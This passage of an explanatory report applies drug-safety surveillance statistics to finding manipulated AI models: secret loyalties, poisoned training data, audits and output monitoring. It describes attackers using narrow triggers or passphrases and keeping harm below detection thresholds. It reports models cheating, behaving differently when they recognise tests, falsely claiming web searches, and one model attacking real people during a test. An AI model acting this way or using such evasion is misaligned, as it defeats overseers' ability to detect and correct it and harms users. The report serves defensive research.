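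Before starting, the researchers set a limit on how long to continue, measured by the number of cases they would expect if the product were harmless. They raise an alarm as soon as the score crosses a fixed threshold, and stop without one if they reach the limit first. Kulldorff and Silva (2017) calculated exact thresholds that keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5% in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*. The threshold is 3.47 for a limit of 10 expected cases, 3.63 for 20 and 4.32 for 1,000, so watching for much longer raises it only slightly.

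With a limit of 20, the alarm goes off if there are 7 cases by the time 2 are expected, or 20 by the time 10 are expected. A single one-sided test at the 5% level would need 6 and 16 cases. The alarm needs more because the count can be checked at any time.

If the product doubles the risk, this test has a 92% chance of detecting it. When it does, it raises the alarm on average when about 7 cases would have been expected without the harm. If the product raises the risk by only half, the chance of detection is 45%, and extending the limit to 50 expected cases raises it to 80%. Kulldorff and Silva consider a longer watch a minor drawback, because the product is already on sale and the monitoring system is already running. A delay in detecting a real harm matters much more, because people keep using the product until then.

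The standard test can raise an alarm after a single case if that case comes early enough. Requiring at least three cases prevents this and lets researchers lower the threshold from 3.63 to 3.29 without increasing the overall rate of false alarms. When the risk is doubled, the change raises the test's power to 94% and slightly shortens the average time to an alarm.

Researchers have tried sequential tests on harms they already knew about. Suling and Pigeot describe a study of the first rotavirus vaccine, which can cause part of an infant's bowel to fold into itself. Wald's version of the test detected the increase in this condition after 2,589 doses. In another study, MaxSPRT detected four of five known drug harms in the records of about eight million people. It gave no signal for two drugs included as harmless comparisons, but two drugs are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms reliably.

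The Datalink began weekly sequential analysis of 23 serious outcomes as soon as COVID-19 vaccination started in the United States. An interim analysis covered 6.2 million vaccinated people up to June 2021 and compared the first three weeks after a dose with the next three. The medical news service CIDRAP reported that no outcome met the criteria for a signal.

These thresholds are valid only if the data from earlier looks stay the same. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods make this assumption, although healthcare records can change after an analysis. Researchers also rarely combine repeated looks with a search of the whole tree. Only one of the 16 applied vaccine studies that Li and colleagues reviewed did so.

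### Bias that no threshold removes

All of these methods assume that the expected count *e* is correct apart from chance. If it is consistently too low, a harmless product will eventually raise an alarm. Suppose the vaccinated people in a study would have had 20% more cases than expected even without the vaccine, perhaps because they were older. With a limit of 500 expected cases, the MaxSPRT threshold is 4.22. The bias alone would push the score to that threshold once about 225 cases were expected. A higher threshold would only delay the false alarm, and more data would make it more likely.

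The Vaccine Safety Datalink ran into this problem early on. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that an older whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to earlier trials. The newer vaccine looked worse because recorded seizure rates had been rising, probably because data collection had improved.

Season had a similar effect on a later search, *Safety signal identification for COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination using tree-based scan statistics* (2023), which covered more than 60,000 possible harms. It found clusters of influenza, cough and COVID-19 more than a month after the Pfizer-BioNTech booster, all with p-values of 0.0004 or less. These clusters probably appeared because the end of the follow-up period coincided with the winter spread of respiratory viruses. The p-values correctly indicated that chance was very unlikely to explain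 the clusters, but the booster was also an unlikely explanation.

Negative controls, like the 34 drugs with no known link to osteonecrosis, can reveal bias of this kind, because any association beyond chance must come from the method or the data. A control can also be an outcome that researchers don't believe the product causes. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) chose 93 such outcomes for the 2009 swine flu vaccine, including a bruised toe and hepatitis C. They tested each outcome monthly for nine months using two designs. One compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, adjusting for age and sex. The other compared each vaccinated person's first 28 days after injection with that person's other time in the same season.

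These are the shares of the 93 harmless outcomes that raised an alarm. The target was 5%:

| Adjustment | Compared with previous year | Compared with the same person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration for bias | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the comparison with the previous year, bias caused more of the false alarms than repeated testing did. Comparing people with themselves worked well here even without an adjustment. The bivalent booster search also compared people with themselves, but that design can't remove the effect of the season, so Schuemie and colleagues adjusted for it separately.

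### Calibrating with negative controls

Calibration uses the negative controls to estimate how large the bias tends to be. Schuemie and colleagues assume that, on a logarithmic scale, the bias follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. They estimate both numbers from the negative controls, allowing for the chance error in each result. If a new outcome has a rate ratio *R* whose logarithm has a standard error *s*, the calibrated test statistic is

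*z* = (ln *R* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *s*²).

In an invented example, a rate ratio of 1.5 has *s* = 0.1. Without calibration, *z* is 4.1 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.00003. If the negative controls give *μ* = 0.2 and *σ* = 0.2, *z* falls to 0.9 and the p-value rises to 0.18. Collecting more data would reduce *s* but not *σ*, so even unlimited data would lower the p-value only to about 0.15. A researcher with this result needs a less biased comparison.

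To calibrate MaxSPRT, Schuemie and colleagues add a random bias, drawn from the estimated distribution, to each simulated harmless dataset. This makes the simulated scores more extreme, which raises the threshold. They update the threshold at every look as data on the negative controls accumulate.

In simulations with bias, calibration often caused the test to miss more real harms. Schuemie and colleagues could not measure this for the flu vaccine because they had no positive controls, which are known harms that a good test should detect. Well-established vaccine harms are rare, and nobody knows their exact size. Doctors also take precautions against them, which can hide the harms in the records.

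Calibration also assumes that the new outcome is subject to the same kind of bias as the negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this a leap of faith, but a smaller one than assuming no bias at all. The assumption is most doubtful when something affects only the outcome under study, such as a news story that prompts patients to ask their doctors about one symptom.

### Scanning a classifier's mistakes

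Similar searches can find groups of people for whom a predictive model is wrong. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, developed such a search for classifiers that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The sum of the predicted probabilities in a group is the expected number of cases. The classifier underestimates the group's risk if many more cases occur than expected, and overestimates it if many fewer occur.

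This search considers any group that the recorded characteristics can describe, such as men under 25 with no previous convictions, and doesn't need a tree. Five characteristics with four possible values each give 15⁵, or about 760,000, groups, because each characteristic can be limited to any of 15 combinations of values. Testing every group one by one soon becomes impractical as more characteristics are added.

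Zhang and Neill therefore use a faster method called subset scanning. For certain scoring formulas, the best combination of values for one characteristic must be on a short list, so the program can skip the rest. This list grows in proportion to the number of values, while the number of possible combinations roughly doubles with each added value. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) uses the same shortcut to look for bias against people who belong to several groups at once.

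As in the tree scan, the threshold comes from simulations. The program repeatedly generates outcomes as if the classifier's probabilities were correct, runs the search on them and records the highest score. Zhang and Neill can also penalize complicated descriptions, so the search selects a simple group unless a more complicated one fits much better. They applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and to data on overdue loans.

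The search can test combinations of characteristics that nobody thought to check, but only if those characteristics are recorded in the data. If a classifier failed only for people living in one town and the data didn't include where people lived, the search could find at most a weaker version of the problem in some larger group.

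## Where models differ from drugs

The arithmetic of drug-safety methods also works when the events are bad answers from a chatbot. But the methods rely on two unstated assumptions that hold for drugs and may not hold for a manipulated model. The first is that a drug has the same effects whether or not anyone is studying it, and the second is that the pill people take in five years will be the same as the one they take today. On the other hand, a tester can do things to a model that no doctor can do to a patient.

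### A harm that somebody designed

Thalidomide harmed whichever babies were exposed to it in early pregnancy. Somebody who manipulates a model can choose whom to harm, and can make that choice to avoid detection in tests. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional example, attackers make a coding model add bugs to American software. If it did this to all American software, the model's developer might notice during its own tests. The attackers could therefore have the model add bugs only when two triggers appear together, such as signs of American code and the name of a particular company. Or they could use a secret passphrase, which their agents inside Western companies would slip into the files the model works on.

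Either option brings the target share, *w*, close to zero in tests, while *w* can stay high for the intended victims. However, a narrower trigger reaches fewer people, and a passphrase works only where somebody has planted it.

The attacker also chooses the manipulated rate, *m*. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt. Suppose an attacker raised this to 20% for one group of customers. A tester who knew which group it was would need about 24,600 programs written for that group, and another 24,600 written for other customers, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting the much larger increase that CrowdStrike reported would take about 410 of each. But if the model wrote a million programs for the targeted group, an increase of one percentage point would mean 10,000 more vulnerable programs.

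An attacker who knows the testers' methods can keep the harm from a manipulated model just below what they can detect. Some drugs also do harm that is too small to detect, but nobody adjusts a drug's side effects to evade the regulator's statistical tests.

### Harms that nobody reports

A patient with liver failure goes to hospital even if nobody suspects the drug, and the diagnosis stays in the records for researchers to find later. Someone who gets a slanted answer has no diagnosis and usually nothing to report. The chat log may contain the answer, but nobody has marked it as a bad event. To count such events, somebody first has to decide what a fair answer would have been. That is fairly easy if a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and much harder if it tends to mention one company's product first.

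An attacker can therefore keep a harm out of the reports by choosing one that people don't recognise as harmful. This is easier with influence than with sabotage. Hidden bugs are useful to an attacker only if somebody exploits them, and a series of break-ins would probably lead investigators to the faulty code and perhaps to the model that wrote it.

### A product that changes within months

Even with good medical records, the risk from rofecoxib took two or three years to show. AI models change faster. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a finding that held for four days. Models that cheated on a task usually kept cheating when testers told them they were in a test. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated much less when told it was in a test.

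It can also be unclear what counts as one product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Developers and their customers can change an AI model's risks by training it further or building it into other software, so bad answers from two altered versions may not belong in the same count. A new name doesn't guarantee a new product either, since two models can have nearly the same design and training data.

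Heavy use partly makes up for a model's short time in service. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 concerns a certain medicine. It then discusses that medicine 10,000 times a day. If manipulation raised the rate of a particular answer from a known 2% to 30%, a tester would have to read only a few dozen of these conversations to detect the change. For a manipulation of this size, the main obstacle is that nobody is reading the conversations, not that the model will soon be withdrawn.

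A manipulation can also recur in later models. If it came from poisoned web pages, those pages may still be in the archive when the company trains its next model.

### Copies, altered questions and exact counts

A patient cannot take a drug and not take it at the same time, so researchers have to compare different people, or the same person at different times. The estimated risk can depend heavily on the choice of comparison, as it did for rofecoxib. With a model, a tester can ask two questions that differ only in one name, keep the model identical, and repeat the test on as many copies as the budget allows without injuring anyone. A trial with 24,600 patients in each group would be enormous, but 24,600 pairs of short programs require only a moderate amount of computing.

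A changed name can still affect an answer for reasons other than manipulation, so the tester needs several names for comparison. The method also works only if the tester changes the detail that triggers the manipulation, so thousands of paired questions about Tibet would not reveal a trigger that involves Taiwan.

The largest gap in voluntary drug reports is that they lack exact counts of how much a drug is used. A company that runs a chatbot knows how many conversations the chatbot had and can estimate how many concerned a given topic. But nobody counts the use of open models that people run on their own computers, and privacy rules restrict who may read conversations, as Anthropic's engineers found in 2025.

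### An audit with five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much a tester's knowledge matters. They audited versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model, that had a secret loyalty to one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them in about 70% of test conversations. They did so in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

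Lamerton and Roger wrote audit questions for different levels of knowledge. They used five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties, or writing the beginning of its answer and letting it continue. Each technique had ten questions, which they asked three times. The results for the three main models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, were:

| Level | What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
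|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Also that models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, and the circumstances in which this model acts on its loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, and whom this model favours | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

At a fifth level the auditor knew everything and had only to confirm it.

Auditors gained more from knowing whom the model favoured than from knowing when it would act, probably because an auditor at level 3 could describe the right kind of user but not name the right politician. Even at level 4, the best result was 17%, or 5 of 30 answers. Across all three models and five techniques, the percentages correspond to 21 of 450 answers, or about 5%.

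That 5% is useful because the unaltered versions of Qwen never gave such an answer to these questions. A single one could therefore be enough to raise the alarm, and each of the three models gave at least five. However, Lamerton and Roger identified these answers by checking for a specific behaviour, which a real auditor at level 4 would not know to look for. Three further versions, trained on data with a smaller share of poison, gave only two such answers in 450.

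Where the measured rate was zero, the true rate could still be above zero. Each model gave 150 answers at each level, so the rule of three puts the upper limit at 2%. But those answers came from only 50 different questions, so a cautious limit is nearer 6%, which is still far below the 70% that the model reached under the right conditions.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds a conversation with the model and adapts its questions. It couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from unaltered ones at the first four levels. At the fifth, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. With the smallest model, however, it appeared in 40% of conversations with the loyal version and 70% with the unaltered version. An auditor who hadn't measured the unaltered version's rate would have taken the 40% as confirmation that the model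 was loyal.

Changing the politician's name gave a clearer comparison and let the model serve as a control in a way that no patient could. With the fixed questions at level 5, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour in 18% of answers about the politician it favoured and in 4% to 8% of answers about four others.

The auditors may have struggled partly because the manipulation was weak. Lamerton and Roger say the loyalty was especially narrow and didn't appear reliably in conversations unlike those in the training data. They think a well-resourced attacker could make it more reliable. Such a model would be more dangerous, but auditors would probably also have more to find.

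### Training data and weights

The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data than in the finished models. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 conversations at random from each of three training sets and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the training set | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
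| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

A random sample from the first set should contain 12 or 13 poisoned conversations, so about 40% of them received the top rating. With counts this small, one out of three, for instance, is consistent with a true share anywhere from 1% to 91%.

Poison in web text would also be much rarer. In each sample, two clean conversations, or about 2%, received the top rating. Suppose poison made up 0.00016% of the documents, matching its share of tokens for the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the ratings were as accurate as in the first sample, only about one in 30,000 top-rated documents would be poisoned. This kind of inspection is therefore much more practical for the smaller sets of examples that companies use late in training than for billions of web pages.

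The poison in this study was also easy to recognise because it openly encouraged extreme acts. Draganov and colleagues, however, made models fond of a person or country using text that looked harmless. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* reports that this text got past even an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked. The essay adds that fondness for a country is much simpler than a loyalty that guides a model's plans, and that nobody knows whether harmless-looking text could plant such a loyalty.

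Records of where training data came from can help when the text itself shows no sign of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies keep auditable records of what they trained on. If somebody later exposes a network of poisoned websites, a company can check whether it trained on them.

A company can also inspect a model's weights, or parameters. This is roughly like identifying every atom in a pill, which chemists can do, but which didn't reveal what rofecoxib would do to the heart. Weights likewise reveal little without a way to interpret them. Lamerton and Roger didn't try this themselves, but they describe earlier work that did. MacDiarmid and colleagues detected backdoors with linear probes, which are simple formulas that classify a model's internal activity. Marks and colleagues found that tools for interpreting this activity could uncover a hidden objective, while asking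 the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. It is still unclear whether probes would work on a model that an attacker had trained to evade them.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a drug, a model may recognise that it is probably in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports this result. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

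Considering whether it is being tested doesn't always change what a model does. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during the company's audits and judged that awareness of being in a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier model Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how large these effects are, or whether they make the model look better or worse.

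In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated on one task in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same sentence, the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose the sentence because it had been the most revealing in earlier experiments.

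Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was about did, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This may explain peralice's different result, since peralice's sentence also said roughly what the benchmark measured.

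A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence when the model may have recognised the test. At the cheating rates for Fable 5.2, a model would have a 1.6% chance of completing ten runs without cheating if it behaved as usual, and a 48% chance if it behaved as it did after the warning. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would measure the post-warning rate more precisely without measuring the usual rate. UK AISI gives evaluation awareness as one reason to interpret its sabotage tests cautiously, including those in which a model never actively continued a sabotage attempt.

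A bad result remains more informative than a good one when a model suspects that it is being tested. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated repeats the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think that nothing is real.

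Evaluation awareness isn't by itself evidence of manipulation. Tests often look artificial, and a more capable model is more likely to notice, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. If manipulated and unmanipulated models are equally likely to consider that they are in a test, the likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing a model do this doesn't change the odds that it was manipulated. A backdoor can stay hidden without evaluation awareness. A model that relies on its own judgment to act on a secret loyalty could use that awareness to hide it, but the 96% figure doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 has been manipulated.

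Testers can make their tests more realistic. When UK AISI built a setting that resembled a coding assistant's deployment inside an AI company, models were much less likely to consider that they might be in a test than with Petri alone.

### The disagreement over secret loyalties

Researchers disagree about how hard secret loyalties are to find. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that they are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires bad goals from ordinary training without anyone intending it. The essay gives five reasons:

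- Defenders can repeat an attacker's procedure on their own models and look for traces that it leaves. The essay calls this a weak claim, because there may not be any.
- An attacker inside an AI company would probably have an AI system do the technical work, so the instructions should appear in employees' chat logs.
- One attacker is unlikely to get into every company, so customers can have models from different companies check each other.
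- After catching an attacker, a company can train a new model with much less fear of a repeat. Foreign states are an exception, because they are hard to shut out for good.
- The people and governments that a model might secretly serve are few enough to check individually. The essay counts about 25 high-priority candidates, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if it includes every insider.

Lamerton and Roger's audit makes the last of these less encouraging, because the right name revealed the loyalty in only about 5% of answers. They suggest testing each candidate in each set of circumstances, with perhaps 20 conversations per combination, but consider a full search too expensive. With 100 sets of circumstances (an invented number), 25 candidates would take 50,000 conversations, which a large company could surely afford, and 2,000 candidates would take 4 million. *How Secret Loyalty Differs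 from Standard Backdoor Threats* also favours a list of candidates, but warns that checking each one takes more work than testing a suspected trigger, which takes one question. A check for loyalty has to separate favouritism from noise in many kinds of situations.

The list is short only because the essay is about plots to seize power. Thousands of companies might want a chatbot to favour their product, and nearly any public figure could be the subject of a slanted answer.

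Comparing different companies' models works for detecting manipulation if the attacker has access to only one company. But poisoned web pages can enter the training data of every company that uses the same public archives, and the models might then agree with each other.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, takes a middle position. They report that people can already train open models to have secret loyalties that escape black-box audits, which examine only a model's outputs. They also mention a model in public use that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. But they think loyalty to a specific beneficiary gives defenders something to look for. The conference version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* concludes that defenders probably need to inspect the training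 data and the model's internals as well as its outputs. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Forethought's summary of Kwon and colleagues' proposals, leaves open whether interpretability tools can detect secret loyalties.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Most of the five reasons depend on things only the company has, such as employees' chat logs and the ability to retrain the model. A company that uses this access could find secret loyalties easier to deal with than misalignment, even if they are very hard for an outside tester to detect.

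### Approval before sale

Outsiders would have more access if a regulator could demand it. The best-known way to arrange this is approval regulation, under which a company must test a product before selling it and the regulator can refuse permission. Carpenter and Ezell examine this approach and find that it fits AI poorly in several respects.

Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a side effect with established tests, and its frequency follows well-understood probability models. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for advanced AI. Carpenter and Ezell discuss catastrophic accidents and misuse, but the difficulty is at least as great with targeted manipulation, because the attacker can choose a harm that testers aren't looking for.

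Regulators also need to know that the tests took place. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and public registration, while an AI company can test a model in private and leave no record of the results. Even drug companies often fail to finish follow-up studies once a product is on sale. Five years after the 2008 approvals, they had completed only 26 of the 85 studies they had promised the FDA.

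Enforcement is the third problem. A company could develop a model without telling anyone, or move the work to a country with weaker rules. The largest training runs are harder to hide because data centre owners can see how much computing power the runs use.

Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this makes approval regulation impossible for AI. The American system for drugs took most of a century to develop. It began with a 1906 law that let the government inspect medicines already on sale and remove them from the market, and review before sale came only in the 1930s.

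## What monitoring of model outputs would need

Monitoring AI models already in use could also begin before any government requires approval. Companies and researchers have already built parts of such a system, mostly for other purposes. To find targeted manipulation, someone would have to count specific kinds of bad answers on specific topics, compare each count with what an unmanipulated model would produce, and investigate the differences.

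### Outcomes and counts of use

The monitoring team first has to define a bad answer. "Discusses the medicine's safety without mentioning any serious side effect on its official label" is a much better definition than "too positive about the medicine", because two people could easily disagree about whether an answer is too positive. The definition should also cover borderline cases, such as an answer that mentions a side effect but calls it a rumour.

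The definition of a misbehaviour should stay the same once counting has started. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. Another model graded the answers, using the same written instructions before and after a release. Stricter instructions after the release could have raised the count even if the model had not changed.

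No list covers every harm, so the team also needs an open-ended search for new ones. Williams and colleagues found that such a search would have caught one new problem before the release of GPT-5.1. The model was using its web browser as a calculator and telling the user it had done a search. Once the team finds a problem like this, it can define it and count how often it occurs.

The company that runs the chatbot also has to supply the number of conversations on each topic, because twelve bad answers are much more alarming in 100 conversations than in 10,000.

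### Cells and comparators

A cell is one combination of topic, language or user group, and type of bad answer. For example, one cell could be answers in Polish that leave out the side effects of one medicine. Cells should form a hierarchy, like the tree of diagnoses in vaccine studies, so that the team can count bad answers for one painkiller, for all painkillers and for all medicines.

People, companies and countries need a branch of their own, because a slant in favour of one company could appear under many topics. Each language also needs a separate count. In the audit of Latvia's election, chatbots cited hostile sources almost nine times as often in Russian as in Latvian.

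Manipulation aimed at particular groups of users is harder to monitor. A company usually knows which product and language someone is using, but it often doesn't know the person's profession or politics, and many users wouldn't want it to guess. Testers can get around this by writing questions in which an invented user mentions such details.

Each cell also needs a comparator to supply the expected rate of bad answers. Comparing the model with an earlier version can reveal a change, but can miss manipulation if both versions learned from the same poisoned pages. Another developer's model helps if the attacker reached only one company, although two companies' models also differ for reasons unrelated to manipulation. If the team compares a cell with the average of many others, it should leave out any that have already triggered an alarm, since they could mask a smaller problem.

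### The same question with the name swapped

Testers can also ask the same question about something similar. Suppose they ask about one medicine, X, and about ten comparable medicines, using identical words apart from the name. These are invented rates of bad answers:

| | Medicine X | Comparable medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 4% | 3% |
| New version | 10% | 4% |

The rate for X rose by 6 points and the rate for the others by 1, so 5 points of the increase are specific to X. This calculation, called a difference in differences, removes changes that affect all the medicines equally, such as a shift to shorter answers. It also removes the effect of any lasting oddity of X, such as a confusing label.

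If the new version's rates were 10% for X and 2% for one other medicine, a single planned comparison would need about 135 questions for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it were one of 10,000 comparisons with a Bonferroni correction, it would need about 500 questions for each name. Both figures assume the questions are not just rewordings of each other.

Testers need to choose the names with some care. If medicine X has fewer side effects than the others, a fair model will describe it more favourably, so testers have to grade each answer against that medicine's label. This is harder for politicians, because no two have the same record and no official label exists. Using several names helps in case one is unusual or somebody has manipulated the answers about it too.

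A swap can reveal a manipulation that was already present when monitoring began, which a comparison between versions may miss. Bad answers may never increase in that case, but the gap between X and the other names would still be there.

### Real conversations and prepared questions

A random sample of real conversations shows what users receive, but some cells will contain very few conversations, and prepared questions can fill those. Asking 100 questions in each of 10,000 cells would produce a million answers, which a large company could collect once for each new version.

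Real conversations also look less like tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with almost all traditional test material. Testers can combine the two approaches by changing a single name in real conversations.

### A worked example

Suppose a company samples 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 concerns the medicine. The cell then contains about 100 conversations a day. Before the manipulation, 2% of answers are bad, both in this cell and everywhere else. Afterwards the rate in the cell is 10%. (These invented figures describe a rarer topic and a weaker manipulation than in the earlier medicine example.)

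The manipulation barely changes the total number of bad answers. The company would normally find about 200,000 a day, and the manipulation adds 8, while chance alone would typically shift the total by about 440. Even if the company knew the ordinary rate exactly, it would need about 66 years of daily totals to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

In the cell, the expected number of bad answers rises from 2 a day to 10. Whether this raises an alarm depends on how many cells the team watches. With 10,000 cells and a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm, a cell raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.000005. If 2 bad answers are expected, the chance of 11 or more is about 0.000008, which is slightly too high. The chance of 12 or more is about 0.0000014, so it takes 12 bad answers in a day to raise an alarm.

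The manipulated model produces 10 on average and reaches 12 on about 30% of days. Counting for longer soon improves the odds:

| Days counted | Expected normally | Expected with the manipulation | Needed for an alarm | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 30% |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 84% |
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 21 | 96% |
| 7 | 14 | 70 | 34 | Over 99.9% |

Each row applies to a team that chooses the period in advance and tests once at the end. A team that checked the running total every day would need a somewhat higher threshold, as in the weekly vaccine checks.

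Watching more cells weakens detection surprisingly little. With 100,000 cells instead of 10,000, triggering the alarm on the first day would take 13 bad answers instead of 12, and the chance of detection would fall from 30% to 21%.

Cell size matters much more. If the cell also included 900 conversations about other medicines, the expected number would rise only from 20 to 28, and the chance of detection on the first day would be below 1%. A cell can also be too narrow. If the team split the 100 conversations evenly among four languages and the manipulation affected all four, the chance of an alarm in any of the four cells that day would be about 6%. The team should therefore count at several levels, because it can't know in advance how broad a range of conversations an attacker has targeted.

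### Mistakes by the judging model

The example assumes that conversations are independent, that the team runs one planned test against a known ordinary rate, and that whoever judges the answers never makes a mistake. Nobody could read 10 million conversations a day, so the judge would have to be another AI model, which would certainly make mistakes.

Suppose the judge catches 90% of bad answers but also flags 5% of good ones. It would flag about 7 of the 100 answers on a normal day and 13 or 14 with the manipulation. The alarm threshold would have to rise to 22 flags, and the chance of detection on the first day would drop from 30% to about 2%. After a week the chance would be about 93%, so the judge's mistakes would delay detection by several days.

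This judge's flags, like those of the knowledge-graph check on medical claims, would be less reliable where bad answers are rare. About 95% of them would be correct on a test set in which half the answers are bad, but only about 27% in this cell before the manipulation. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide, because a judge that approved every answer in the cell would be right 98% of the time. Norén, Meldau and Ellenius warn in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (2025) about test sets that have an unrealistic share of positive cases or leave out difficult ones. Their examples come from drug safety, where companies and regulators use AI to find particular kinds of reports.

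The judge model may also have learned from the same poisoned pages, in which case it could mark the slanted answers as correct. Using a judge from another company is safer, and giving that judge a written list of side effects to check the answers against is safer still.

Conversations are also not always independent. After a news story about the medicine, thousands of people may ask nearly the same question, so one ordinary error would appear many times. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more from week to week under the same model than when a new model replaced it. OpenAI's updates to its models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A team should therefore check how much harmless cells vary over time and raise its thresholds to match.

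### From an alarm to an explanation

After an alarm, people should read the flagged answers mixed with some unflagged ones from the same cell, without knowing which are which, because readers who expect a problem are more likely to see one. With a 5% chance of any false alarm on a given day, false alarms would occur on about one day every three weeks, so this reading would add little work.

If the answers really are bad, the team can rerun the conversations. It keeps each one up to the user's last message, removes the reply, and has both the old and the new version of the model write a fresh one. If both versions do equally badly, the users' questions have probably changed and the model hasn't. The team should rerun all 100 conversations in the cell, not just the 12 with bad answers, because some of those 12 were bad by chance and would look better the second time anyway.

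This rerun tests a single suspicion, so the usual 5% significance level is enough. If the old version gave 2 bad answers in 100 and the new one gave 10, the p-value would be about 0.03.

A rerun can mislead if it doesn't reproduce the original conditions. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Most of their largest errors arose because conditions in the reruns, such as how the model's tools behaved, differed from those in real use. A team can check for this by rerunning the new version on its own conversations and seeing whether the rate stays the same.

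The team can then change one thing at a time. Swapping the medicine's name for another shows whether the slant is specific to that medicine, and turning off web search shows whether the slant comes from pages the chatbot looked up. If the slant remains without search, the next step is to look for documents about the medicine in the training data.

This requires a reliable record of the training data. Forethought recommends that companies keep a record of everything that goes into training and make it impossible to alter afterwards, because an insider could otherwise add poisoned documents without leaving a trace. If the team finds suspicious documents, it can train one small model with them and one without. A difference between the two would show that the documents can cause the slant, but not that somebody planted them.

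### Planted cases

If a monitoring system ran for a year without raising an alarm, there might have been nothing to find, or the system might not work. Positive controls, which here are examples of manipulation planted on purpose, can help distinguish these two cases.

The simplest kind of test checks the counting. Every day, somebody adds a random number of bad answers, eight on average, to a randomly chosen cell the size of the one in the example. If everything works, this should raise an alarm on about 30% of days. If it raises one on only 10% of days, the judge is probably missing bad answers, or the software is sorting conversations into the wrong cells.

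A more demanding test uses a model that somebody has actually manipulated. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison leading models. Forethought suggests a similar contest between attackers and defenders, in which each side improves its methods in turn. The people running the monitoring shouldn't know which models have been manipulated or what the manipulation is.

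Measuring the miss rate well requires many planted cases. If the system detected 18 out of 20, its true detection rate could be from 68% to 99%. Even if it detected all 20, it could be missing up to 14% of such cases. These figures also apply only to manipulations like the planted ones, and a real attacker may try something else.

### What OpenAI already does with conversations

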